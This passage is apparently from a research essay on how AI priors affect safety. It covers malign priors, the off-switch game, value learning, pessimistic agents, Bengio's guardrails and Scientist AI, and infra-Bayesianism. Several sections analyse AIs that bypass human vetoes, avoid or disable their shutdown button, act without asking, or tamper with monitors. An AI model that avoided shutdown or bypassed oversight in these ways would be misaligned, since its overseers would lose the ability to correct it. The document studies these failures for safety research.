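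Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason. He thought that if simulated copies of our world are common, a good reasoner should take seriously the possibility of being in one, so a prior that gives this possibility weight would be correct. He changed his mind because Solomonoff's prior doesn't take into account that a computer inside the world has to be making the predictions. The prior allows for the data to come from the middle of a star or a cloud of dust. It therefore penalizes the hypothesis that the data really come from a robot's camera for the bits needed to pick out that camera, although anyone who builds a robot already knows where its data come from. Manipulators who look for decision-makers avoid part of that penalty, so their hypothesis may get more weight than it should.

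Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. The argument requires many conditions to hold at once, and even if they all held, the manipulators would have no overwhelming advantage.

No AI can run Solomonoff's prior, but David Matolcsi (2024) thinks the argument still matters in practice, because a more general argument works without that prior (*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*). A review published with Xu's post likewise claims that the danger requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about which universes are likely to simulate it. Future AIs could have all three.

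A commenter on that review doubted that any such reasoning could persuade a person to stab their family and suggested that an AI could stop and ask for help whenever a strange hypothesis conflicted with its ordinary aims. The reviewer answered that an AI that stopped for every small conflict would never get anything done, and that one that stopped only for larger conflicts would still act on a hypothesis it considered astronomically more likely than the truth.

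Designers could instead change the prior. Xu discusses the speed prior, which also penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time. A program that ran for 2¹⁰⁰ steps would lose the equivalent of 100 bits, which would count heavily against universes like ours, where life takes billions of years to evolve. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that a strict limit on running time would usually exclude the true laws of physics along with the manipulators, leaving the AI with a misspecified prior.

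## What an AI believes in advance about people and their values

Even if an AI's prior includes the true laws of physics, it must also include beliefs about people. A Friendly AI would learn what people want mainly from what they say and do, and its conclusions would depend on what it already believed about their honesty and competence. In Yudkowsky's curiosity example, the AI trusted its programmer largely because the programmers had vouched for their own reliability.

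### The limit on trust in programmers

Yudkowsky calls this difficulty the "Crisis of Bayesian Affirmation". People tend to hear "trust me, I'm reliable" as circular, and often as an attempt at manipulation. Yudkowsky thinks the circularity is harmless as long as the claim is true. If programmers give 100 statements a probability of 95% each, and 95 turn out to be true, an AI that trusted those probabilities has accurate beliefs.

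An AI that relies on its programmers' word for their own trustworthiness can trust them only so far. Both trustworthy and untrustworthy programmers will say that they are trustworthy, and if they are equally likely to say it, then by Bayes' theorem hearing it doesn't change the AI's credence. Suppose a mature AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers are so caught up in evolved biases that they overstate their confidence in everything, including their own reliability. Its confidence in what they affirm then can't exceed 99.8%, whatever they say. Only some other reason to trust them could raise that limit.

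Programmers might try to avoid this by writing a belief directly into the source code, without recording who affirmed it. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent AI will eventually realise that programmers wrote the code too, which makes the belief one more thing they told it. He therefore regards the limit as inherent in telling any general intelligence anything, rather than as a flaw in his design. Exaggerating their confidence doesn't work either, because if programmers claim 99% confidence in 100 statements and only 95 are true, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 95%.

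Honest mistakes by the programmers do limited damage, because the AI can check a doubtful claim with reasoning methods they taught it, provided that errors in the claim and errors in the methods are mostly independent. A deliberate lie is much worse, because a liar also has a motive to corrupt the methods for detecting lies. An AI that caught its programmers lying about something basic might have to throw out nearly everything they had taught it.

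The argument is convincing against absolute trust, but the 0.2% comes from the AI's beliefs about human nature, not from a theorem. An AI that put the chance of systematic overstatement at 20% would stop at 80% confidence. A good track record could correct that estimate on questions of physics, where the AI can compare what the programmers said with what happened. This is harder for claims about what people value, because the AI would have to check them mainly against other things people say and do.

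### The off-switch game

Yudkowsky had also argued that an AI unsure of its goals would want to keep hearing from its programmers. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a precise result of this kind.

In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for a certain person. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, who knows whether the action is good.

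Suppose the action will bring either a benefit of 1 or a harm of 2, and the robot is 60% confident of the benefit:

value of acting = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

value of waiting = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Waiting wins because the person vetoes the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both benefit and harm. With two possible outcomes, the gain from waiting is

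Δ = the smaller of (chance of benefit × size of benefit) and (chance of harm × size of harm)

which here is the smaller of 0.6 and 0.8. The gain exists only because the veto carries information. A robot has no such reason to let lightning switch it off, since lightning strikes good plans as often as bad ones.

At 99% confidence, the gain from asking shrinks to 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Suppose asking takes time and attention worth 0.05. Acting is then worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 and asking is worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, so the robot acts without asking. With these values, it stops asking once its confidence passes 97.5%.

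That 99% confidence may be mistaken. If the odds are really 60/40, acting loses 0.2 on average, while asking gains 0.55. The robot won't discover this by calculating the value of asking, because it uses the same 99% in that calculation.

Designers can't assume that asking a person is no burden. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a LessWrong post, imagines a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, which would make it safe but practically useless. The post also shows that the theorem depends on the game having only one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and the person tells the robot to shut down after it proposes an action worth −1. The robot correctly infers that this action is bad, but it stays on because some other action might be worth 1 and it has 99 rounds left to find it. The post fixes this by letting the person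 say "wait" as well as "shut down", so that the robot can infer from a shutdown order that there is nothing better to try.

Designers also can't just make the robot very unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when it is as uncertain as the evidence justifies. An overconfident robot will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one won't get much done.

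### When people make mistakes

The theorem also holds only if the person never presses the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The robot has to weigh its uncertainty against the person's unreliability, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

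Suppose the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, and asking is free. The robot proposes its action and the person vetoes it:

| Robot's confidence in the benefit before asking | Its credence, after the veto, that the veto was a mistake | Expected value of going ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | −1.78 |
| 99% | 84% | 0.52 |

Both robots know how often people make mistakes, and both update correctly on the same veto. One gives way, while the other, more confident robot concludes that the person is probably wrong. If a veto would physically stop the confident robot, it expects a better outcome if it doesn't ask.

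*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of misunderstanding a person's preferences can give an AI reason to act without asking. In its example, an AI assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking Alice and following her answer is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences, but if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it doesn't, Rob does better to book without asking. Alice could mislead Rob by lying or by deceiving herself about what she wants, and Rob could also mishear her.

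A robot arguably shouldn't defer to someone who is probably mistaken, and Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning looks sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. This objection seems right, because the design removes the need for perfect goals only by relying on a good prior about people.

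*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) asks whether designers could give a robot priors that favour deferring to people. They could, for example by exaggerating the chance of harm. But the robot's safety would then depend on a false belief, which *Creating Friendly AI* had ruled out, and the robot would also waste people's time.

Even an accurate prior and a perfectly rational person don't guarantee deference if the two sides know different things. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI has some code that will delete a user's unwanted files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

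| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. She should say no on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an average of 1 across all four cases. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The AI bypasses the user for her benefit, but an overseer who saw only that it had acted without permission might reasonably see this as a fault. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less.

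### Carey's faulty value learner

In all these games, the AI assigns some probability to the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. Researchers now usually call CIRL games "assistance games", in which a person and an AI share a goal but only the person knows what it is.

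In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's values. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the AI values the risky action at either 2 or 54. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because that action looks better than the safe one under both of its hypotheses. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, the result is −50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, which the other cases can't offset because no outcome is worth more than 2.

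A shutdown button doesn't help, because this AI treats an order to shut down only as evidence about which of its two hypotheses is true, and shutting down isn't the best action under either.

Carey then considers an AI that obeys the shutdown order without working out whether it should. The person can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty AI will avoid the button if it can find a way to. Rewarding the AI for shutting down creates another problem, because if the reward is large, a correctly programmed AI will shut itself down too.

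The example is contrived: Carey chose the numbers so that one error would ruin the game. The AI is certain of its reward formula apart from a single unknown, and it doesn't suspect a bug. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem as a wrong sign, with trivial changes to the example. This is plausible, because the AI fails when it has ruled out the truth, and the exact figures don't matter. In the off-switch game, a robot that gives zero probability to harm will interpret every veto as a mistake.

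A commenter who advised on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. That's true, but an off switch is meant for when something has gone wrong. Carey argues that the switch shouldn't depend on the designers getting the whole prior right, and prefers a small shutdown module that people can verify separately.

The problem can get worse over time, because an AI that keeps learning about someone's preferences becomes less uncertain about them and so has less reason to defer. This does little harm if it has learned the right preferences, but an AI with a misspecified model usually becomes confident too. The same commenter imagines an AI that is convinced a person loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that they are biased against admitting their plain tastes.

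### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't learn what someone wants from their behaviour alone. In the ice cream example, it couldn't tell whether the person wants chocolate or wants vanilla and keeps choosing badly.

They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R says how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p turns values into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. Together they produce a policy π, which says what the person does in every situation:

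p(R) = π

The AI sees the behaviour and has to work out both parts. Consider a man who buys a lottery ticket every week:

| What he values | How he turns his values into actions |
|---|---|
| Money and a little excitement | Fairly sensibly, but he overestimates small chances |
| Doing exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | He would do the same things whatever he valued |
| Not doing what he does | He always picks the worst option |
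| Having no money and no excitement | By the reverse of the fairly sensible method |

All five explanations predict everything he does equally well, so Bayes' theorem leaves the ratios of their probabilities unchanged, even though most people would choose the one in the top row. Experiments wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The explanations never make different predictions, unlike green and grue, which do so after a certain date.

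The result matters because the explanations call for different kinds of help. An AI that accepted the explanation in the bottom row would try to make the man poor and bored. If an AI makes no assumptions about how rational people are, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy for this kind of problem, a preference for simple hypotheses, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as in Solomonoff's prior. The shortest program that describes the man's true values and planner can be extended with a short instruction that applies the planner to the values, which gives his policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into the explanation that he values exactly what he does and pursues it perfectly, so that explanation can't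 be much longer than the true one. Similar steps produce the explanation that he values nothing. Reversing both the planner and the values takes little more than two minus signs, so the bottom row is about as simple as the top.

Under such a prior, even a difference of a few bits in length would matter, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the true explanation to be the shorter one. In some programming languages, the reversed explanation is shorter.

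The prior probably favours degenerate explanations, such as that the man values nothing, over the true one, because a true account has to say how strong each bias is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. If an account with such details took 1,000 more bits than the policy alone, the prior would favour a degenerate explanation by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is longer, but can't prove it. They point out that a formal definition of a reasonable account would probably be enough to solve the problem.

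### Supplying assumptions about people

People make these judgements all the time. When a friend loses at chess, they assume that she wanted to win and played badly, not that she wanted to lose and played well. Because different people often agree about such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and didn't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building some of them into AIs. Their theorem rules out learning values from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not from behaviour together with a few true assumptions about people.

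What people say could help, for instance if the man says he regrets buying the tickets. But his statement is also behaviour, and it is evidence about his values only if the AI assumes that people usually mean what they say about regret. Yudkowsky's programmers asked for the same kind of trust.

The most common assumption, noisy rationality, is that people usually choose what is best for them and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This rules out someone who always picks the worst option, but it is not exactly true of people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the standard models of behaviour misspecified in most applications. For example, someone may take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. An AI that assumes people are equally impatient about every one-day delay will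 misread one of these choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that modelling the specific ways in which people are irrational can improve inferences about their goals.

Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer both preferences and beliefs from choices. A woman who carries an umbrella on a sunny day may expect rain or may just like the umbrella. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists and AI researchers have handled this with different assumptions because they have different aims. Sometimes the goal is obvious, as when a tennis player serves to win the game, and researchers can take it as known and infer what the player believes. Some predictions about people's behavior in new circumstances are also the same under any of the assumptions. An AI that relied only on these predictions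 would have a sounder basis for its decisions, but they won't cover every decision it has to make.

How much an AI can learn about people's values depends heavily on what it assumes about people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. If the AI assumes only that such people eventually do about as well as they could have, it can learn their favourite option in each situation, but not in general how they rank the rest. It needs that ranking whenever the favourite is unavailable. If it instead assumes noisy rationality, it can learn much more, but a person who fit that assumption exactly would already have to know the value of every option.

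Even a fully rational person's choice can leave an AI unsure what they want. Suppose the AI gives equal credence to two hypotheses: that a guest wants tea, and that the guest is indifferent between tea and coffee. If the guest takes tea, the AI's credence that the guest wants tea rises only to 2/3, because a guest who wants tea always takes it and an indifferent guest takes it half the time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that inference from a single choice is limited in this way whenever everything that is best for one goal is also best for another. In a certain class of games, the AI can overcome this limit if people choose partly to teach it and it interprets their choices accordingly. An indifferent guest would then take coffee to avoid giving the wrong impression, so the AI could infer that a guest who takes tea wants tea. But if guests don't actually choose this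 way, the AI will be too confident in that inference.

In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), the AI intervenes to identify a user's hidden biases instead of only watching. Interventions can distinguish any two accounts of a person that predict different responses, but not the explanations in the lottery table, which predict the same response to every intervention.

### What assistance games can now do

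Assistance games can no longer be dismissed as too hard to solve outside toy problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier work had handled fewer than 20. Only the person sees the blueprint. The assistant watches what the person builds, predicts which block belongs in each place, and plans its moves from those predictions. If it has made a wall too tall and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it breaks the others.

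In tests, real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also reduced the number of blocks that players had to place or break.

The assistant needed a model of how people play, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. The two models built on the assumption that people play almost optimally finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas real players finished 42%. Those two also predicted the players' individual moves badly. The model the researchers chose combined planning with imitation of recorded play by five people, and it finished 44% in the same time. This supports the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann by showing that designers can replace a crude assumption about human rationality with something learned from data.

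But the researchers knew what the players wanted, because they had given them the blueprint. They could therefore tell a mistake from an unusual preference, which nobody can do from behaviour alone. To use such a model on people with goals of their own, an AI has to assume that they pursue those goals in much the same way as goals researchers give them. This normative assumption is reasonable for building a house but less obviously right for deciding how to live, where nobody has a blueprint to check it against.

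Work on language models uses the same method. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removes some of the details from a detailed description of an image, then trains an assistant to recover them by questioning a simulated user, who may run out of patience. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to assistants that decide when a question is worth asking. It deliberately gives its assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user the assistant meets. This is sensible, because a test in which the assistant's beliefs about people are exactly right could not show what happens when those beliefs are wrong.

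Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training general assistants this way, instead of the usual method of rewarding answers that people rate highly. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the person, because the judge would have access to the real task. The assistant's beliefs about people would come largely from the model that played them, so any mistake in that model's portrayal could become part of the assistant's prior.

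*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant together earn at least about 63% of what the best pair of strategies would have earned, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. Guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed method too, and a good average over many rounds offers little protection if an early mistake is permanent.

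All of this work takes for granted that people have a fixed set of values for an AI to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an AI in an assistance game assumes a person has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. If people's values are partly unformed, or change in response to what the AI does, then the prior excludes the truth, and asking more questions will only lead the AI to the closest utility function the prior includes.

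*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids the issue by not inferring goals. Its coding assistant writes only text that is predictable to a language model, such as routine code, then stops so the programmer can make the next real decision. The assistant still needs accurate beliefs about what people are likely to type, but it can check those beliefs against what they actually type. It doesn't need to know what the program is for, so it would help equally with a harmful one.

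## Designs that do not rest on a single prior

If an AI averages over its hypotheses, its safety depends on the weights it gives them. The overconfident robot in the off-switch game and the AI that released its microbe too early both reasoned correctly from a bad prior. Several proposals try to limit the damage by having the AI consider the worst case among several plausible views before it acts. Some keep a single prior but don't average over it, while others use a set of priors.

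### Sets of priors and the maximin rule

Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of probability functions. Someone who can't say whether the chance of rain is 20% or 40% can keep the whole range. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a "credal set" if it is closed and convex, meaning it contains its limits and every weighted average of its members. Supporters think such sets suit Knightian uncertainty, where a reasoner has no good grounds for any particular probability.

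The usual way to act on a credal set is the maximin rule. The agent works out each action's expected utility under every prior in the set, then picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that this rule follows from natural axioms about preferences, so, like the Bayesian rule, it has a formal defence.

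Suppose an AI for a water company can add a new compound to the supply. Adding it is worth 10 units if the compound is harmless and −200 if it is toxic. Doing nothing is worth 0.

| Prior | Credence that the compound is toxic | Expected utility of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| The only prior of a Bayesian AI | 2% | 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8 |
| Lowest prior in a set | 1% | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9 |
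| Highest prior in the same set | 10% | 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 200 = −11 |

The Bayesian AI adds the compound. An AI that uses the maximin rule with the set of probabilities from 1% to 10% does nothing, because the worst expected value of adding the compound is −11, and doing nothing has a value of 0.

The cautious AI can still learn. If each clean laboratory trial halves the odds that the compound is toxic, the AI's highest credence falls from 10% to 5.3% after one trial and 2.7% after two. The worst expected utility of adding the compound is then 4.3, so the AI adds it.

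An AI would never add the compound if its set contained every credence between 0 and 100%, though such a set might seem safest. However many clean trials the AI saw, some prior in the set would have started high enough to still be at 99%. Designers therefore have to decide, before the AI has any evidence, which priors are too extreme to include.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) keeps a single prior but changes how the agent acts on it. The agent's hypotheses are world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow its actions. At each step, the agent ranks these models by posterior probability and selects them in order until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

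An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who could be a human. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its posterior, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

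Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event E that is simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

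1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true environment, and c is explained below. The mentor might still cause E, but the theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime, and the designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

The proof uses the same construction that kept AIXI in its greenhouse. For every such event E, the agent's hypotheses include a world-model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The number c is this model's prior weight divided by the true environment's. No observation before E can refute the model. If β is high enough to keep this model among the plausible ones, any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

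The required β can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, then for a 99% guarantee the agent can ignore only a hundred-billionth of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while first, and the agent could then use its posterior as its new prior. If this raised w to 1/2, the agent could ignore five parts in a million.

This reply works for w but not for c. The true environment and its copy with the threat predict the same observations until E happens, so watching the mentor cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. Under a simplicity prior, c is about one in a billion for a threat that takes 30 extra bits to describe, and about one in a thousand for one that takes 10. For any given β, the agent therefore most reliably avoids events that its prior makes easy to describe, which may not be the ones people most want to avoid.

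The theorem also applies to good events. The first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as the first accident of a new kind, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to the mentor to cause either one first.

The main assumption is realizability, because w has to be positive. Cohen and Hutter can make this a weak assumption by including all computable environments, but then the agent cannot be run. They describe it as tractable only with a very simple class of world-models, which is the kind most likely to leave out the true environment.

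### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that can block an AI's actions. They consider several theories that are all compatible with the data. One of them is right, but we don't know which. Averaging the theories' estimates of an action's risk can underestimate it if the wrong theories give lower estimates. Using the highest estimate can't underestimate the risk, because the right theory's estimate is at most that high.

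Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail discards the least plausible ones. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. It blocks an action if any remaining theory puts the probability of harm above a set limit.

For example, suppose the limit is 10% and there are four theories:

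| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Share of the combined posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| C | 8% | 30% | 8% |
| D | 2% | 90% | 2% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 5.3%, so a guardrail that averages allows the action. With an α of 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps A, B and C, finds a worst case of 30% and blocks the action. With an α of 0.1, it keeps only A and B, finds a worst case of 2% and allows the action. Since 2% is below the 5.3% average, a badly chosen α can make the cautious guardrail more permissive than the one that averages.

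The guarantee shows how small α has to be. Let P be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ an acceptable chance of failure. If

α < δ × P

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept, at any time and for any action. This holds because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

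Nobody knows P, since knowing it would mean knowing which theory is true, so designers would have to guess a lower limit. If they think the true theory has a prior of at least 1% and want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005. If the true theory takes 100 bits under a simplicity prior, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³², and a different universal machine could change that figure enormously. The bound still holds under a bad prior, but the guardrail must keep far more theories.

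A version without α applies when the data are independent samples from one fixed source. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. With enough data, that theory's estimate of the risk is at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't produce independent samples from a fixed source.

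### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game they call the exploding bandit. (In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards.) The agent has ten actions and up to 25 rounds. Each action has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to an action's average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. The bandit explodes and the game ends if the reward in any round exceeds a threshold roughly equal to the best action's average reward, so the agent is drawn to the dangerous actions.

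A guardrail given the true list almost eliminated explosions over 10,000 games when its limit on harm was low. It did badly with a limit of 10% per round, as expected, since a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. When α was near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was near 1 because the guardrail rarely intervened. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged, sometimes slightly more safely and sometimes slightly less. A 95% guarantee in this game would require an α below 0.00005.

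The cautious guardrail's discouraging results come from a game that favoured averaging. The researchers drew the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent used as its prior. Worst-case reasoning is meant for situations in which the prior is wrong, and the experiment didn't include any.

Keeping several theories has another advantage that the game couldn't show. One theory might define harm as actual harm, and another as harm that the monitoring system records. While the monitors work, both theories fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both, and it can block the first attempt to tamper with the monitors if the theory based on actual harm counts tampering as harmful. Cohen and Hutter argue similarly, but informally, that a pessimistic agent would not seize control of its own reward signal.

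### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system, called Scientist AI, to supply the probabilities that a guardrail of this kind needs. One part generates causal theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions. The system has no lasting goals, and its only outputs are probabilities. People could use it for research or to check the actions of other AIs.

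In July 2026, the Montreal nonprofit LawZero released a formal safety case for the Predictor, the central component of the Scientist AI it is developing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the Predictor to match a Bayesian posterior computed from one prior and one fixed dataset. The dataset treats most text as something a person said rather than as fact. For example, it records that the Flat Earth Society made a claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it has no direct incentive to steer events.

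Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors differ in how far they are from the target posterior, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones at any one distance. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the disasters they have in mind require many false assurances that all support the same plan, and random errors rarely do that. They concede that nobody can compute either number in practice, and that the theorem is simple algebra once one assumes that C has a limit.

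The definition of "dangerous" matters for the problem of priors because it measures the risk of harm by the same posterior that the Predictor is trained to match. If a bad prior led that posterior to treat a toxic compound as harmless, a Predictor that matched it perfectly would recommend the compound and still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that the prior and the data are neutral, exclude honest mistakes caused by missing data, and leave open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

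The 2024 bound was about the true probability of harm, and it used a search for cautious theories to deal with errors in the posterior. The 2026 theorem instead addresses the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals, and it depends on a single posterior. Designers could use both by having the Predictor supply the posterior for a cautious guardrail, but they would need to choose α again.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. This holds when accuracy means closeness to the posterior, as it does in the paper's theorem, but a posterior can be far from the truth.

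The guardrail in the 2026 design also checks one answer at a time. It withholds an answer that would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer. If 1,000 answers each raised the odds by 1% and the effects compounded, they would multiply the odds by about 21,000. The design therefore requires a separate check on the whole series of answers.

Scientist AI is still mainly a research programme. The safety case specifies what the data-labelling method must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method, and LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

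### Infra-Bayesianism

Both the pessimistic agent and the oracle bound require the true theory to be among the AI's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is meant to weaken this requirement. A complete description of a world that includes the AI is too complex for the AI to use, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be true without describing the world completely.

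*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can describe the movement of objects fairly well with ordinary probabilities, but can only give a set of possible distributions for people's behaviour. In their framework, a hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round the environment may pick any distribution from the set, even one chosen to thwart the AI.

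They measure an AI's performance by its regret. Let V be the highest average reward that an AI could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the environment's choices. After T rounds,

regret = T × V − total expected reward

If regret grows in proportion to the square root of T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of 10√T is 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. Appel and Kosoy characterise the classes of hypotheses for which an AI can achieve regret that grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. They also prove square-root bounds for two important cases, but their algorithm is too slow to use.

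In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for the case where rewards are linear and each hypothesis constrains an action's average outcome with linear equations. The algorithm records which average outcomes its observations have shown to be possible. It tries actions it has no data on, and otherwise picks the action with the best worst case among the possible outcomes. It doesn't need to learn about outcomes that the environment never produces. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as the square root of T, which is close to the best possible, and its computing time is manageable. However, several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which is usually taken to mean that no fast algorithm exists.

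These bounds are useful only if designers supply a class of hypotheses with at least one that is both true and informative. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but the reward it guarantees may be close to nothing. The bandit results also assume that earlier actions don't affect later rounds, so they don't cover irreversible mistakes.

### Updating a set without abandoning a plan

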